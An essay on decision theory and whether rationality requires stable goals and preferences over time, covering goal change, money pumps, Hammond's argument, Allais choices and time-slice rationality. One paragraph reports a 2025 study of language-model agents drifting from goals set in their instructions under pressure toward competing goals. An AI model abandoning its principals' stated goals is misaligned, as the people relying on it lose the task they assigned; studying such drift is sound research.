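Keeping a goal is not always the best way to achieve it. Suppose Sia's only goal is to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing it replaces that goal with the sole goal of pushing the right button, and pushing the right button switches her goal back. If she has nine turns and starts on the left, she alternates and pushes the left button five times. An agent determined to preserve the original goal would never push the left button, because even one push would change the goal.

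The assumption that chance picks Sia's desires is also a large one. Gallow grants it for the sake of argument, but points out that an agent trained for a task might be more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless other things it could want. Even if the assumption holds, his calculation can't settle the dispute with Southan and colleagues, because it builds in the first formula, in which Sia compares the outcomes of changing and not changing by the desires she has before she decides. Gallow shows how often such an agent would keep its desires, but the timing argument is about whether rationality requires an agent to compare outcomes that way.

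In 2025, Rauno Arike and colleagues tested whether language-model agents keep the goals people give them. They stated a goal explicitly in each agent's instructions, then exposed the agent to pressure towards competing goals. Every model drifted to some degree, although the best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with supporting software, kept to its goal almost perfectly over more than 100,000 tokens. Drift was correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the preceding text as that text got longer. These findings about particular systems are useful to developers, but they don't show what rationality requires. An agent that slips into copying an earlier pattern hasn't decided to give up its goal, and it may never have had the goal except in the sense that someone typed it into the instructions.

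## Does rationality require stability over time?

In the timing argument, an agent drops a goal and then fails at nothing it still wants. But a person whose preferences change can lose something he wants both before and after the change, such as money. Suppose a man owns B. On Monday he prefers A, so he pays a trader $1 to swap. On Tuesday he prefers B and pays $1 to swap back. He now has B again but is $2 poorer. Alex lost money on computers because his preferences were circular, but this man's preferences are consistent on each day, so the fault, if there is one, seems to lie in the change from Monday to Tuesday.

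### Paying for A and then for B

The trades are not always a loss. If the man uses A on Monday night, he has paid 2 for a night's use, as people do when they hire a car. To rule this out, suppose that A and B are contracts that take effect on Wednesday, and that he cares only about which one he holds then.

Foresight would protect him from this loss, because on Monday he can work out that if he buys A he will swap it back, so he refuses the first trade. But foresight exposes him to a different loss. Suppose he owns A on Monday, prefers it, and knows that on Tuesday he will be able to swap it for B free of charge. The trader offers to cancel Tuesday's swap for a payment of 1. He pays because he expects to end up with B otherwise, and he is left with A and 1 less. He could have kept both A and the 1 by turning down the swap on Tuesday, and on both days he prefers A with the 1 to A without it.

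It is less clear that such losses make him irrational. Suppose Ann and Ben share a purse. Ann prefers A and decides on Mondays, while Ben prefers B and decides on Tuesdays. They could make the same two trades and be 2 poorer, but nobody would call either irrational for having different tastes. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak compares a person at two times with two players in a game. On the standard view, two players can each do the best they can given what the other will do, and still reach a result that is worse for both than another they could have reached. A minority of theorists think the players should settle on a joint plan and each do their part, which is resolute choice for two people.

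Thoma (2017), in *Advice for the Steady*, asks what standard the man has failed to meet. If the standard is his preference between complete outcomes on the day he chooses, he met it both times. On Monday he preferred A with one unit less money to B, and on Tuesday he preferred B with two units less to A with one unit less. We can criticise him only because he wanted money on both days and gave up two units for nothing. Like the criticism of the retirement saver, this criticism therefore relies on a desire that lasted. That desire gives him a reason to refuse one of the trades, but no reason to settle permanently on A or B.

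### Hammond's argument

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond made the more ambitious argument that anyone who judges each choice only by its consequences must maximise expected utility. As Thoma reconstructs it, his proof has two main premises.

The first is that the order of events in a decision tree should make no difference. An agent should end up with whatever it would have picked if it had fixed its whole plan at the start. Hammond thought that if an agent's choice depended on the shape of the tree even when the available consequences were the same, the agent must be responding to something other than consequences.

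The second premise is that at each later point the agent chooses as if the remaining options were the whole decision problem. It ignores what could have happened earlier but didn't, and it predicts that it will make its later choices the same way.

Now suppose an agent prefers gamble X to gamble Y. It enters a lottery that gives it a choice between X and Y with probability *p*, and otherwise gives it Z. By the second premise, it will pick X if it gets the choice. By the first, it must also pick X when it fixes its plan at the start. It must therefore prefer

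X with probability *p*, otherwise Z

to

Y with probability *p*, otherwise Z

for every Z and every *p* above 0. Von Neumann and Morgenstern used this condition, the independence axiom, in their theorem. It is a version of the requirement that value adds up across branches. With some more technical assumptions, for example that the agent can rank all gambles, expected-utility theory follows.

### Allais's choices, one step at a time

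The economist Maurice Allais had already described preferences that break the axiom. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets, and the prizes in millions of dollars are as follows.

| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| First choice, risky | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Second choice, safer | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second choice, riskier | 0 | 5 | 0 |

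Many people pick the safe option in the first choice and the riskier one in the second. No utilities for money can produce both preferences. Let the utility of nothing be 0, of a million 1, and of five million *x*. The first preference requires 1 > 0.89 + 0.1*x*, so *x* must be less than 1.1. The second requires 0.1*x* > 0.11, so *x* must be more than 1.1.

In the sequential version, the agent first learns whether the ticket is above 89. If it is, she chooses between a million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of five million. Otherwise, her prize no longer depends on her choice. This later choice is the same in both problems, yet she planned to take the million in the first and to gamble in the second. If she treats identical choices alike, she will abandon one of her plans.

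Buchak's theory of choice under risk, risk-weighted expected utility, allows Allais's preferences and lets us calculate which plan fails. We start with the utility of the worst outcome and add each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function of the improvement's probability instead of the probability itself. For the cautious agent in Buchak's examples, the function is *p*². If five million has a utility of 2, the calculation runs as follows.

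| When she compares them | Safe or safer option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| First problem, before the draw | 1 | 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 |
| Second problem, before the draw | 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 | 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 |
| Either problem, after a ticket above 89 | 1 | (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65 |

In the first problem she plans to take the million, but if the ticket is above 89 she gambles. Before the draw, planning to gamble would reduce her chance of at least a million from certainty to 0.99. This lowers the plan's value to her by about 0.02, while a one-in-ten chance of the larger prize adds only 0.01. After the draw, the chance of the larger prize is ten in eleven, which easily outweighs the risk. A more cautious agent would still take the million after the draw, so she would abandon her plan in the second problem instead.

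Her utilities and caution stay the same throughout. She expected to hear whether the ticket was above 89, and her plan covered both answers. The fixed-goal assumption therefore holds, but the reliable-plan assumption fails.

### Which premise to reject

A sophisticated chooser accepts Hammond's second premise and rejects the first. She predicts she will gamble, so in the sequential version of the first problem she doesn't count "take the million whatever the ticket" as an option.

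This can make her turn down free money. Suppose she can take the safe million dollars now, or first be paid 100 dollars to hear whether the ticket is above 89. If she listens, she will go on to gamble, and she ranks the gamble plus 100 dollars below the safe million, so she refuses the offer. If she had listened and then taken the million anyway, she would have had 1,000,100 dollars for certain.

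The philosopher Rachael Briggs objects that this better result was available to the agent, since she could have performed each step. Buchak replies that the agent could never choose both steps at once. At the start, she could choose only whether to listen.

A resolute chooser accepts the first premise and rejects the second. She takes the 100 dollars, hears that the ticket is above 89 and keeps to her plan of taking the million, although she would have gambled if she had faced the same choice on its own.

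Thoma argues that each premise is attractive only under a different view of what a choice should serve. If an agent should do well by her preferences among the prospects still open to her, the second premise follows, and it doesn't matter that she would have chosen differently at the start. If she should do well by her preferences among the prospects she had at the start, the first premise follows, and she has no reason to treat the later choice as if it stood alone. One could ask her to serve both sets of preferences, but Thoma answers that a conflict between them calls for a compromise rather than giving one of them up. This seems right. An expected-utility maximiser satisfies both premises automatically, but that gives someone with other preferences no instrumental reason to adopt the maximiser's.

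### Rationality at a single moment

Buchak connects sophisticated and resolute choice with two views of what an agent is. Sophisticated choice is natural if a person is a series of momentary agents who can influence one another but not decide for one another, and resolute choice is natural if the agent is the person who lasts through all these moments.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends the momentary view in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). He holds that, when we judge rationality, we should treat one person's attitudes at two times much as we treat the attitudes of two people. On his view, no requirement of rationality compares Monday's preferences with Tuesday's, so the man with the two contracts has not broken one.

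One of Hedden's reasons is that what a person ought to think or do depends on her own perspective. If the strike traveller wakes up with no memory of her plan and no note about it, it would be harsh to call her irrational for not following it. His other reason comes from puzzles about personal identity. If a machine destroyed a man's body and built two exact copies, philosophers would disagree about whether either copy was the original man. If rationality required people to keep to their own earlier plans, each copy would have to settle this dispute to find out whether the man's plans applied to him. It seems more sensible for each to start from what he now believes and wants.

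The view still allows us to criticise how people respond to evidence. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden replaces the usual rule for updating with a requirement that one's beliefs fit one's present evidence. The traveller who hears the rumour should think a strike more likely than not because of what she now knows about rumours and strikes, whatever she thought last night. Hedden also holds that people should defer to those they regard as experts. By this standard, Homer can ignore what he will think at six in the morning if he expects to be half asleep.

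Podgorski (2016) objects in *A Reply to the Synchronist* that some requirements govern processes, and processes take time. Suppose a woman spends an afternoon trying to work out whether 1,517 is prime, but each time she gets halfway, forgets why she was doing it and starts again. Her beliefs may fit together at every moment, yet she is reasoning badly. Hedden replies that there may be requirements on reasoning, but only derivative ones. On his view, a pattern of reasoning is good if it tends to give people better attitudes at particular times. This answers the example, but a habit of keeping to plans could be good for the same kind of reason, so the reply gives his opponents much of what they wanted.

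Partial plans raise a similar difficulty, because a person has to fill them in at some point, though perhaps not on any particular day. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues that a theory of rationality needs at least one requirement that extends over time, a requirement to fill in such plans, though it also explores whether a requirement about single moments could replace it.

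The argument from identity may also discredit too many requirements. Hedden (2019), in *Rationality and Synchronic Identity*, points out that it is irrational for one agent to believe both a claim and its denial, but not for one agent to believe the claim and another to believe its denial. In some puzzle cases, it is unclear whether there is one agent or two even at a single moment. If unclear identity were enough to discredit a requirement, it would also discredit the ban on contradictory beliefs.

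### Governing oneself over time

Since about 2012, Michael Bratman has added an argument from self-government to his earlier case for stable plans. A person governs herself when her own standpoint guides her actions, and that standpoint consists largely of her plans and her policies about what matters. If she intends two things she knows she can't do together, she has no clear standpoint on the matter. To govern herself over time, she also needs her plans at different times to fit together, much like the intentions of two people painting a house together.

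Bratman concludes that something is wrong when a person intends to do something, remains confident that their reasons adequately support it, and then drops it anyway. Larry does this when he gives up football for fatherhood even though he still thinks football would be a perfectly good career. The man with the contracts may not be doing this, since by Tuesday he no longer thinks A is the one to have.

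Bratman deals with temptation by appealing to a further end, that of governing one's life over time. If the retirement saver has this end, then when she is tempted to spend the money, she has a reason to save beyond the value of the pension. That reason may be enough to change her preference, as Bratman also suggests for the self-torturer when he reaches his planned stopping point.

Someone might not care about governing her life over time. She might act on her own standpoint every day, change it often and enjoy the variety. Bratman accepts that an agent could lack this end, but replies that a person who plans, and who asks herself why she keeps her plans consistent, will find that she values governing herself. It would be strange for her to value this at each moment but not care about governing herself over time.

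The reply is convincing for people who run their lives by plans, but less so for an agent that rarely makes any. It also makes the case for stability depend on an end that the agent may not have. Hedden could accept that people with this end should take the means to it, since that is a requirement on what they want now.

### Stability for those who want it

Thoma reaches a similar position by a different argument. She asks whether the standard requirements of decision theory, such as having orderly preferences and choosing what one most prefers, help everyone to get what they want. In one of her examples, a woman choosing between three flats wants space, a good view and a short commute. The flats rank as follows.

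| Flat | Space | View | Commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the office | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| On the hill | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |
| In the suburbs | 1st | 3rd | 2nd |

If she compared the options in pairs and chose whichever better satisfied most of her three desires, she would choose the hill over the office, the suburbs over the hill, and the office over the suburbs. To rank all three consistently, she has to reject one of these results, and her desires may not determine which.

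Suppose a renter first ranks a flat in the suburbs above one on the hill, and the one on the hill above one near the office. The letting agency offers her the flat near the office, then the one on the hill, then the one in the suburbs, and she accepts each offer. By the time the agency offers her the first flat again for a fee of 25 dollars, she ranks it highest, so she pays and ends up with the flat she started with and 25 dollars less. Her preferences were consistent at every moment, and her desires for space, a view, a short commute and money never changed.

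She could have avoided the loss by keeping to one ranking, but she could also have gone on changing her mind and refused the last offer. Both serve her desires equally well, unless she also wants her dispositions to choose to be stable. Thoma therefore concludes that the standard requirements bind only people who have this further desire. Thoma extends the conclusion to Allais's choices, where someone could either adopt preferences that fit expected-utility theory or make an exception whenever her usual preferences would lead to a certain loss.

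Thoma herself raises the objection that people often don't know what offers are coming and forget past ones, so a woman who means to refuse only the costly trade may not recognise it. A steady ranking would protect her whether or not she valued steadiness for its own sake. Thoma answers that this doesn't help justify a requirement meant to apply even to people who know and remember everything relevant. Steadiness also has a drawback. If the self-torturer adopts a fixed ranking under which he stops at setting 300, he has to refuse the step to 301 even when nobody will ever offer him another.

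The objection still gives most of us a good practical reason to be fairly steady. The strength of that reason depends on our memories and on the people we trade with.

A permissive theory also gives less guidance about what people should do and is less able to predict what they will do. In *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, Thoma discusses a colleague of the economist Paul Samuelson who refused an even chance of winning 200 dollars or losing 100 but said he would accept a hundred such bets. If he weights a chance *p* of doing better by *p*² and values each dollar equally, one bet is worth −100 + 0.5² × 300 = −25 dollars to him, while the hundred together are worth more than 4,000. Whether he should accept today's bet therefore depends on whether he considers it alone or with all the others he will face in his life. A theory that allows him to do either is less useful to him, though the freedom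 it describes may still be real.

### Preferences that depend on the question

The woman choosing a flat has clear desires but an unsteady ranking. Kim argues in *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* that people often have no ranking at all until someone asks them for one. His main example is an experiment that Fischer and colleagues published in 1999. They asked college students to compare two jobs that differed only in pay and holidays. Job A paid $31,500 with 15 days of holiday, and job B paid $36,500 with 5 days. When the students had to choose, most preferred B.

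Later the students saw job A beside a job with 5 days of holiday and no stated salary, and had to name the salary that would make the two equally attractive. A student who wrote 40,000 dollars should prefer A to job B, which offers the same 5 days but pays only 36,500. Most students reversed their preferences in this way.

They had learned nothing new about the jobs, and presumably they liked money and holidays as much as before. Kim concludes that people construct many of their preferences for the decision in front of them. He also thinks nobody can have coherent preferences over everything. That would require an opinion on every possible outcome, however odd, and rationality can't require what no human can do.

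He therefore proposes that coherence is local to each decision. People have fairly stable values, such as wealth, leisure and health. For each decision they adopt a goal, in a narrower sense than usual, that determines which of these values count and how to trade them off. A runner might aim to finish a marathon as long as she does herself no lasting damage. She should then prefer finishing in pain to dropping out healthy, and dropping out healthy to finishing with a permanent injury. If she aimed to finish no matter what, she should reverse the second preference. Her preferences are coherent if they fit the goal she has adopted, even if they differ from her preferences in her last race.

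This seems to excuse anyone who takes a narrow enough view. Kim imagines a man, Steve, choosing between two bets with equal expected winnings, one of which comes with a flogging. If Steve's only goal is to make money, he can be indifferent between them. Kim replies that Steve can also ask which goal to adopt, and that if he did, he would choose one that took the flogging into account. So Steve's goal is a poor one by his own values, even though his preferences fit it.

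Kim treats the students the same way. A student might think about saving money when she chooses and about travelling when she names a salary, and be coherent both times. If she then considered how to evaluate job offers in general, she would see that she had no consistent strategy. Her fault, if she has one, appears only when she compares the two decisions.

The experiment varied the question, so it doesn't show that people's values drift over time. But it suggests that what stays fixed is probably not a utility function over particular jobs. In one situation Kim mentions, experimenters put people through a money pump, and these reversals clearly disappear. People who don't want to keep losing money then have a reason to make their answers agree, which they may not have had when they were only filling in a questionnaire.
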